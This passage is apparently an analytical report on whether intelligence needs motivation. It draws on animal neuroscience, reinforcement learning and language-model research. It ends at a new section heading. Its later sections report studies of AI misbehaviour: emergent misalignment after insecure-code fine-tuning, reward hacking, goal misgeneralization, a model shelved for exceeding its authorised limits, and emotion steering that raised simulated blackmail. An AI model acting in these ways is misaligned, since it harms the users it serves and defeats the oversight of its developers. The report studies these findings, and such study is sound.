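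*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how valuation could have evolved, using the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", an internal test that rejects a bad action before it kills the animal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Bacteria have simple versions that make them change direction when the concentration of food falls. Selectors that evolved later work further ahead, so an animal can avoid a thorn bush without feeling the thorns.

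The argument is sound for animals, but it applies to the whole animal rather than to the part that thinks. If Byrnes is roughly right about the brain, the cortex could work out where the berries are while the hypothalamus and brainstem make the animal want them. The argument also assumes that thinking is useful only when it guides the thinker's own behaviour. A chess computer's calculations are useful because they guide the people who use it, and those people keep it running whether or not it wants anything.

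Heylighen accepts this difference. He argues that users select AI systems for usefulness, so the systems pursue goals that come from outside and have no drive to maintain themselves. He makes an exception for AI agents that could copy themselves with variations, because selection would favour those that spread best, and they might evolve values that conflict with ours. Even so, selection favours only the motives that help a particular kind of thing survive and reproduce, and for most octopuses these do not seem to include attachment.

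### Patients who reason well and choose badly

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in surgery for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests. He could list ways of handling a social problem and predict the consequences of each, but said afterwards that he still wouldn't know what to do. In ordinary life he lost his job, savings and marriage. Another patient with similar damage spent almost half an hour weighing two possible dates for an appointment, then readily accepted the one Damasio suggested.

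Damasio proposed that past experience attaches bodily feelings, which he called somatic markers, to the options a person considers. These quickly make some options feel bad and others good. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, prevents this. Patients with this damage can still reason but choose badly, so Damasio concluded that good decisions depend on affect.

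Much of the experimental support comes from the Iowa gambling task. A player takes 100 cards from four decks, without knowing in advance what they contain. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, and every card in the other two pays $50, but some cards also carry a loss. In one of the $100 decks, half the cards carry losses that average $250, so the average result per card is

100 − 0.5 × 250 = −$25

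The other $100 deck has the same average, but its losses are rarer and larger. Both $50 decks return an average net gain of $25 per card. Healthy players usually come to prefer the $50 decks, while patients with ventromedial damage tend to keep choosing the $100 decks.

In 1997 Damasio and colleagues reported that healthy players start choosing the better card decks before they know which ones are better. The players also sweated more when they were about to choose a bad deck, apparently before they could say it was bad. This would mean that feelings guided their choices before they knew which decks were better.

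Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions in the 1997 experiment had missed much of what the players knew. The experimenters had asked players only what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland repeated those questions with 20 students and had another 20 rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses in a detailed questionnaire. They also judged choices by the results each student had seen so far, because the order of the cards makes the $100 decks look better early in the game.

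Whenever asked, most of the students could identify one of the two decks that had served them best. Students who chose well could nearly always report enough about their wins and losses to justify their choice. Only two seemed to choose well without being able to give figures to support their choice. One of them was choosing more or less at random, and the other could explain her preference in words.

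So healthy players probably don't need unconscious feelings to find the better decks. But they still have to care about winning, since knowing that a deck loses money isn't enough to make anyone avoid it. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues pointed out in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that Maia and McClelland tested no patients and didn't measure skin responses. In the 1997 study, three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad and kept choosing them, so ignorance alone doesn't explain their choices.

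In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making* (2005), Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the $100 decks no longer began with a run of wins. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. Their main difficulty in the original game may have been giving up a preference they formed early, rather than a lack of feeling.

Even if Damasio is right, patients like Elliot are weak evidence that intelligence needs affect, because they keep so much of their intelligence. They suggest that running one's own life well takes more than reasoning. The gambling task requires only that the player prefer more money to less, not that they have any particular human emotion.

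### Reward and learning

Motivation may matter more for acquiring intelligence than for using it. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. It learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could arise from learning to maximise reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and keep other squirrels from stealing them. The paper argues that in a rich enough environment, an agent would need perception, memory, language and social intelligence to maximise a simple reward.

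One of their examples is the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames in Go. AlphaZero learned to handle all three from that reward.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the hypothesis is almost meaninglessly vague, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This is partly fair, because they define a good agent as one that gets a lot of reward, perhaps with algorithms nobody has discovered yet. If getting a lot of reward in some environment requires language, a good agent there will have language by definition.

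*Reward is enough* also claims that powerful agents will learn the abilities associated with intelligence by trial and error, which could turn out to be false. The paper cites successes in board games, Atari games and robotic gripping, but concedes that these environments are far narrower than the natural world. It also gives no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. A published response, *Scalar reward is not enough*, argues that some aspects of intelligence require several separate rewards rather than a single number.

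Even if reward is enough for intelligence, intelligence might not need it. Silver and colleagues come closer to claiming that it does when they criticise the alternatives. They argue that learning to predict gives a system no principle for choosing actions, and that learning from human examples limits it largely to what people already do, much as many recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would not teach anyone to build a nut harvester.

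But an intelligent system might not have to choose actions for itself. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report the engineer Eric Drexler's view that a collection of AI research tools could become superhumanly intelligent without containing any agent that plans to achieve a goal. They also report the worry that developers would be too tempted to turn such tools into agents. That worry may be justified, but it is about developers' incentives rather than what intelligence requires.

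In the preprint *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) include motivation in their definition of intelligence, along with the ability to predict signals, understand causes and learn from experience. On their view, a system that only predicts doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse, so it has nothing to work towards. To rank them, it needs what they call grounding, a consistent connection between its symbols and something outside those symbols.

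Ma and Narayanan do not think an agent needs a body, and they reject the idea that intelligence has to come from a struggle to survive. They argue that survival is just a difficult, long-running goal in a complicated environment, and that a different goal could replace it in a digital one. They imagine a language model that earns money online by selling code and data processing. A person sets the goal and helps with things like identity checks, but the agent has to come up with all the ideas. They also treat affect and the ability to create new goals as features of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general.

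They define intelligence to include motivation, so they cannot use the definition as evidence that the other abilities depend on motivation. Someone who defines intelligence as what a system can work out would call a purely predictive system intelligent, and would disagree with them mainly about what the word means. Their requirement for motivation is also weak, because their money-making agent meets it with a goal that someone else chose.

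If learning does require reward, almost any reward might be enough. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might have to understand tides, invent machinery, persuade people to help and found a company. They conclude that intelligence may often be "orthogonal to the goal" behind it, because many different rewards could produce similar abilities. An agent that learns from a reward may not come to want that reward, so we can infer little from the argument about what an intelligent agent will pursue.

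### Relevance

Heylighen's main argument is more ambitious, because he concludes that the orthogonality thesis fails for real intelligence:

1. In any realistic situation, there are far too many possible courses of action to examine them all.
2. An intelligent system therefore has to ignore nearly all of them from the start.
3. To do this well, it needs a sense of what matters, and that depends on values.
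4. Intelligence and values are therefore inseparable.

Heylighen illustrates the number of possibilities with chess. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. For a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. A computer a million times as fast could search only about four chess moves further ahead, because 30⁴ is already 810,000. Heylighen calls this difficulty the frame problem, though the term originally referred to the narrower problem of specifying what an action leaves unchanged.

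He is right that something has to narrow the search, but it need not be a rich set of values. AlphaZero's only goal was to win, and it learned through self-play which moves were worth considering. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018) reports that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 60 million for the conventional program Stockfish. AlphaZero still won their match. A system with one rigid goal can therefore be excellent at judging what is relevant, at least in a game.

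Heylighen's best reply is that chess has fixed rules, whereas in the real world there is no limit to what could turn out to matter. But large language models handle many open-ended tasks, and he explains this without attributing values of their own to them. In his account, they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible. Since people's priorities shape what they write, the models also learn what people would consider relevant.

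Heylighen describes these models as remarkably intelligent, but says they have "acquired preferences" rather than the inherent values of an organism that has to keep itself alive. If both descriptions are correct, intelligence doesn't require a system to have values of its own, because a learned sense of what matters to people is enough.

Such a sense could be knowledge without being motivation. A burglar and a night guard both notice an unlocked window and know why it matters, but they want different things to happen next. Heylighen could answer that a language model doesn't separate knowledge from motivation, because the same learned probabilities determine both what it considers and what it writes. If so, the model has something that works like motivation, but the content of that motivation comes from the writing it learned from and its later training, not from intelligence itself.

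Heylighen is also too confident about how much protection this content gives. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Heylighen says there is zero probability that a language model would suggest using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in human common sense would lead it to do so.

Yet Heylighen warns that a model trying to save a user's job might look for incriminating evidence to blackmail the user's boss. Blackmail is harmful, but it is a relevant and plausible step towards the goal. People have written a lot about blackmail, fraud and murder, so a system that learns what people find plausible will learn about those too. He proposes further training and safeguards, which wouldn't be necessary if a sense of relevance guaranteed good behaviour.

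Heylighen adds that organisms have many competing values, which keep them from pursuing any one to extremes, and that a system with a single overriding goal would be less flexible. This may well be true, but a system could have dozens of competing values that don't include concern for people.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Heylighen rejects Bostrom's thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use that skill to cure diseases, but also to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate digits of pi forever.

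The idea goes back to David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. A man can work out that his house is on fire and where the door is, but he won't leave unless he wants to avoid being burned. Hume also denied that reason could determine what people ultimately want, so in his view intelligent action needs some motive, but intelligence doesn't supply a particular one. The arguments from selection, decision-making and learning support the first claim and are compatible with the second. They would count against the orthogonality thesis only if they showed that intelligent action needs a specific motive.

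Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate people on their own, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

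Some people think that intelligence brings morality with it. Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* cites an approach based on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve its purposes, so it must claim a right to them and, to be consistent, grant the same right to all other agents. But needing something is different from having a right to it. A paperclip-making agent could want its own freedom, understand that people want theirs, and see no reason to let them have it.

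### Possible, easy to build, or likely

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis may mean different things by it. The most modest claim is that intelligent agents with almost any goal are possible in principle. Armstrong admits that even this is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could not function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unmanageably complex.

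With these exceptions, the claim is hard to deny. Someone who denies it has to say that for some ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, no efficient agent could exist, even if a whole society spent a million years trying to design one. They also have to say that the society could not pursue the goal effectively itself. But people could surely use their ordinary common sense to organise a society around making paperclips. Heylighen may be right that no agent could calculate the best possible way to make paperclips, but an agent can be dangerously good at making them without knowing the best way.

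Bostrom did not claim that all goals are equally easy to build into an intelligent system. He expected simple goals to be easier to build in than human-like values, and he noted that a combination of intelligence and goals could be logically possible without being practical to create. Language models complicate his expectation because they learn a great deal about human values from human writing, and there is no comparable body of writing by systems with simple goals such as maximising paperclips. Making a system follow human values reliably is a further problem. Armstrong argues only that developers who could build human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals, since human goals alone range from those of saints to those of serial killers. He acknowledges that his arguments don't prove this.

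Even if an AI could have any goal, some goals may be more likely than others. Armstrong rejects the strongest claim, that all goals are equally likely, because a particular team will build an AI with particular methods and aims, and will probably focus on a narrow range of goals.

Most of Heylighen's evidence about language models counts against this last claim, and he may be right that learning from human writing makes ordinary human preferences much more likely than a passion for paperclips. But those preferences would come from the writing, so a system that learned from other data, or was rewarded for other things, could be just as intelligent and have different preferences.

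## Capability and motivation in trained networks

An animal has drives before it has learned much. A newly hatched chick pecks, seeks warmth and cheeps when it loses its companions. According to Byrnes, a steering subsystem supplies such drives while the rest of the brain is still learning about the world. Developers build a large language model in the opposite order. In pretraining, the network learns to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly written by people. In post-training, developers use examples, feedback and rewards to shape how it responds.

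### Prediction first, character later

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another, to reduce the prediction loss. For each token (a word or part of a word), this is

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the token that came next)

The loss is about 0.11 if the network gives the right token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. The formula includes no term for whether one state of the world is better than another, so a network that predicts a ransom note well gets the same low loss as one that predicts a letter of condolence equally well.

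Information about what people want and feel helps a network predict what they write. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. The network therefore learns about a wide range of human motives before it has any settled character of its own. Post-training then teaches it to write as one character, the assistant.

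*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. It describes a view in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and the assistant's values come from whatever those fragments contain, including things its developers never intended.

Some evidence for this view comes from persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Adding a trait's vector to the network's activity strengthens the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted early in pretraining still work on the model after post-training, and concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts its strength. But that strength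 matters a great deal, since two people who both know how to flatter can differ enormously in how often they do it.

### Motivation that developers build in

Reinforcement learning lets developers supply something like a drive from the start. In *Neural Networks with Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019) gave a network its position in a small grid and its current motivation for each of four resources. Each resource had its own room, and entering that room earned a reward equal to the current motivation for the resource and reset that motivation to zero. The motivation then rose by 1 per step, up to a cap.

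An agent that hops between two rooms earns 1 per step. With a high cap, it can do better by touring all four rooms and spending three steps in each. It earns 9 on entering a room after nine steps away, then 0, then 1, which averages 10/3 per step. With a cap of 1, the same tour earns 1, 0 and 1, or 2/3 per step, so hopping is better. Networks that received their motivation as an input learned to hop when the cap was low and to tour when it was high. Without that input, only one network in 41 learned the tour, although it was the best strategy in three quarters of the simulations.

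The design separates what the agent has learned from its current motivation, so its behaviour can change without any change in its weights. Similarly, the rats approached a lever associated with salt as soon as they needed salt. However, Shuvaev and colleagues built this separation into the network, and a language model has no separate input for motivation.

Developers can also reward an agent for exploring, which is useful when other rewards are rare. A simple version is

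total reward = outside reward + β × prediction error

where the agent predicts what it will observe next, and β is the weight on being surprised. The agent gets a bonus for going where its predictions are poor, and the bonus shrinks as it learns.

This works badly if something is impossible to predict. Suppose an exit 20 steps away gives a reward of 10, and β is 0.2. A new stretch of corridor produces a prediction error of 5, which halves with each visit, so the bonus falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. A television next to the agent has 16 squares, each of which turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction for every square is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per square and 4 for the screen, however long the agent watches. The bonus therefore stays at 0.8 per step.

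Once the corridor is familiar, an agent with 100 steps earns 80 by watching television throughout. Watching for 80 steps and then walking to the exit earns 64 + 10 = 74, so the agent never leaves. Halving β makes the walk worthwhile (32 + 10 = 42, against 40), but the agent still watches for the first 80 steps. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put a television with random channels into a virtual maze and found that agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

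One remedy is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then receives a reward of 2.5 in the corridor when its error drops from 5 to 2.5, and none at the television, where its error stays at 4. This is closer to epistemic curiosity because it rewards learning instead of surprise, but the agent has to estimate how much it is learning, which is harder than measuring its error.

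A language model doesn't need a curiosity bonus in pretraining because people have already chosen the text it learns from. This is consistent with the functional-dependence reading.

### A reward is not yet a goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a trained network doesn't necessarily want whatever its developers rewarded, although people often describe reinforcement learning agents as trying to maximise reward. In his account, reward makes the network more likely to take certain actions in certain situations, and it can do this without giving the network any interest in reward.

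Turner imagines someone pressing a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations behind the action, such as those for recognising rubbish and grabbing it. The AI may later discover what the button does, but its training hasn't taught it to want the button pressed. It also has a reason not to press the button itself, since doing so could make it stop caring about clearing up rubbish.

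Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. Natural selection similarly favoured animals that passed on their genes, but it produced animals that want food and mates and have no interest in genes.

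Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without using a model of the world to plan. He also noted that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning on a pretrained language model. This gap is important because such a model has already learned what tests and rewards are. If it works out how a grader will score its answer and then gets a high score, training may strengthen that kind of reasoning. Turner accepts that reward can become a goal, as it has for some people. His argument still shows that we can't infer a network's goals from its training objective, so we have to look at what it does.

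### Skill without the intended goal

An agent can keep its abilities in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call goal misgeneralization. The classic demonstration, in their paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. They trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

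In training, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, so nothing favoured learning to get the coin over learning to go right. Placing the coin in random positions in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

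Langosco and colleagues found different mistakes in other experiments. Agents that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze usually chose a yellow gem over a red line when later offered both (89 per cent of 102 trials). In another game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only chests earned a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agents tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

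The coin result is less clear than it sounds, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time and a normally trained agent about 59 per cent, and suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. An agent that never had to look for a coin may also not have learned to recognise one, so its failure could be partly a lack of knowledge. Langosco and colleagues also use "goal" only for what an agent's behaviour appears to optimise. Even in this limited sense, two agents that are equally good at dodging monsters can have different goals, and head for different places, because of a small difference in where their trainers put the coins.

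### Narrow training and broad character

In language models, a little training can change much more than the behaviour it targets. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning, or further training, OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a set of selected questions, whereas the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change. The change seems to depend on the kind of assistant the examples portray, one that secretly gives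 users insecure code they didn't ask for.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with other datasets, with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into more interpretable features, to compare models before and after fine-tuning. A feature associated with toxic characters controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

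In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models. By strengthening single features, they could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and by adjusting features in a misaligned model, they could return it almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

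Stories can also shape the assistant directly. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on third-person stories about human characters. The characters' traits could transfer to the assistant even though the stories contained no direct evidence about what it is like. The patterns in the stories were sometimes arbitrary, such as helpful and friendly characters talking about crows in response to a trigger.

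The size of the effect varies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They used a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to partly predict how well it would answer that question afterwards, so the outcome depends on what the model was like before fine-tuning.

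These experiments separate motivation from capability in one respect. Six thousand examples of bad code are far too few to teach a model most of what it knows, but they can change how it treats people. The experiments also show that traits with no logical connection can appear together. Careless code comes with contempt for humans, probably because human writing associates both with the same sort of character.

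### Repairing conduct and keeping ability

If conduct and ability were tightly linked, correcting a model's conduct would damage its abilities. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and used the score to choose what to try next.

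For all ten failures, the leading method improved performance on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large, with similar gains. The methods largely preserved scores in general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following.

That last finding is partly built into the procedure, because the evaluation rejected methods that clearly lowered any of the three capability scores. A method passed unless the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the new score lay below the interval for the old one, so a modest loss could go unnoticed. The experiment therefore shows that training can change conduct while mostly sparing ability, which would be impossible if the two were inseparable, but not that it usually does. Some of the ten failures are also hard to classify as problems of conduct or of ability. For example,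 a model that makes claims its source doesn't support may be indifferent to the truth or may have poor reading comprehension.

Developers now treat capability and motivation as separate questions when deciding what to release. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Nobody suggested that it lacked capability. The public can't examine the tests, so the report is better evidence of how OpenAI assesses its models than of what motivates this one.

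### Do preferences become more coherent with scale?

Some researchers think that capability does bring something like values with it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They then tried to assign each outcome a utility, a number representing how much the model values it. Because models don't always answer the same way, each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

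P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.125, the input is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of numbers fits a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent.

The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, larger models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

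Larger models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from overlapping data, which would explain the similarity without the fixed-content reading, on which intelligence brings particular motives. The models are even less independent than birds and mammals, and twenty models trained on much the same web pages may provide little more evidence than one. Larger models may also be more coherent partly because they understand the options better, since a model that misreads the options will contradict itself whatever it values.

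Several papers from 2026 question whether the preferences are as coherent as they seem. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the same set and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. If a model's preferences are coherent, a more desirable version should never do worse than a less desirable one against the same alternative. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed this test in 25.3 per cent of cases, the middle one in 54.1 per cent and the largest in 41.3 per cent. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent. Larger models did not consistently do better.

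This test is strict because a single dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 90 per cent chance of going the right way, only 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, of cases would pass. The low scores are therefore compatible with fairly mild inconsistency, but harder to reconcile with the claim that coherence grows steadily with capability.

Preferences about time look even weaker. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounted future money much as people do, but they left models without consistent discount curves out of the main analysis. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested the stability of 30 models' preferences by varying details such as the order and labels of the options, and concluded that language models lack stable time preferences like those of humans. *LLMs Contain Multitudes*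 (2026) argues that preferences also change with the context in which a model is used.

Even a coherent preference may not motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models and then asked them for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised.

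| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea to make an effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

Promises of preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, although the models could clearly do better when told to. Similarly, Schmidt's apathetic patients could squeeze a handle harder on request but hardly did so for more money. The comparison is limited because the patients were offered real money, while a model may treat a sponsor's promise in a prompt as fiction. Harmful outcomes did lower quality, so the models do not simply ignore stated consequences, but Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because post-training had probably taught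 models to avoid them.

Mazeika and colleagues have good evidence that models rank outcomes with some consistency when asked to. But motivation in this report also includes how hard a system pursues something, and the rankings had no measurable effect on that in these tasks.

### Emotion concepts that affect behaviour

Research on emotion gives a better reason to doubt that a language model's knowledge and motivation are separate. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the network's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector. These vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentions taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changes with whether the dose is safe or dangerous.

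Sofroniew and colleagues then had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud the elderly. They scored each activity with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rate higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rate lower (r = −0.74). Because these are only correlations, the researchers also added the vectors while the model read about some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, the model would now choose an activity it had previously chosen half the time about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile" added.

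The vectors affect behaviour as well as stated preferences. In an experiment from the same paper, which Goldenberg and Gross (2026) cite in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a model could blackmail someone in a simulated company. Strengthening "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 per cent, and the opposite change reduced it to zero.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and say the term doesn't imply any subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross think even this is an overstatement. They argue that emotions reorganise how a person thinks for the length of an episode. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to flee. In their view, Claude has learned concepts of emotions, and these influence its output as any other part of the context would.

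Goldenberg and Gross are right that nobody has demonstrated such a reorganisation in Claude, and Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found no persistent activity corresponding to the assistant's mood. But Goldenberg and Gross also make the stronger claim that the model's fixed structure rules out any narrowing of attention. In this kind of network, the weight given to each earlier word depends on the content, so researchers could test whether the "afraid" vector makes the model attend more to threats. Their other objection, that human emotions lack consistent neural signatures, relies on a view that Barrett defends and Panksepp rejected.

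The steering experiments show a bias in choice, which is part of what this report means by affect, but they provide little evidence about learning. They also bear on the distinction between knowledge and motivation, illustrated by the burglar and the night guard, who both know that a window is unlocked but want different things. In Claude, the representation that helps describe a desperate character can also make the assistant act desperately, so the network uses at least some of the same representations to describe a motive and to act on it.

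The capacity to represent emotion probably comes from pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can read emotion from internal activity as accurately in models without post-training as in models with it. Post-training reorganises these representations but does not create them. Nothing in training on chess games alone would lead a network to develop them, however well it played.

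### Exploration and curiosity

Exploration is a useful test case because it requires both skill and motivation. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) tested language models on a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Most models discovered fewer elements than people did. They tended to favour uncertain combinations, while people also considered which elements could lead to the most new discoveries. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did better than people. The other models' weakness therefore looked more like too little thinking than a lack of interest.

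Scores on a harder test then rose very quickly. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 per cent at release. The foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory of what had happened.

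Only the 62.7 per cent is comparable with the earlier scores. Between the two September tests, the model got better software for keeping track of what it had found, which was enough to raise its score from solid to almost perfect. Nobody had given it a stronger urge to explore, so treating the score as a measure of curiosity would wrongly suggest that the new software had made the model far more curious.

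A player can explore these games well without being curious for curiosity's sake, because it has to find out how a game works in order to win, just as a hungry crow has to look into a tube to get food. The scoring also compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, so a player that spent actions on an interesting but irrelevant mechanism would lose points. Training for success in these games should therefore favour agents that look for information only while it is useful.

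Testing for epistemic curiosity would require experiments more like those on kea and macaques. Researchers could let an agent that already had its full score take further actions, at a small penalty, to find out how some remaining part of the game worked. If it often did so in games unlike those it had trained on, it would be valuing the information itself. A language model might have learned that habit from a curiosity bonus or from the many inquisitive people in its training text. An agent that stopped as soon as it had won could be just as good at exploring.

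## What the animal evidence says about the goals of AI

For a long time animals were the only intelligent things anyone could study, so many predictions about what AI will want are based on animals. Some people conclude that AI will be harmless, some conclude that it will be dangerous, and others look for animal motives that developers could copy. The evidence supports some of these arguments much better than others.

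### AI did not evolve, so it will not seek dominance

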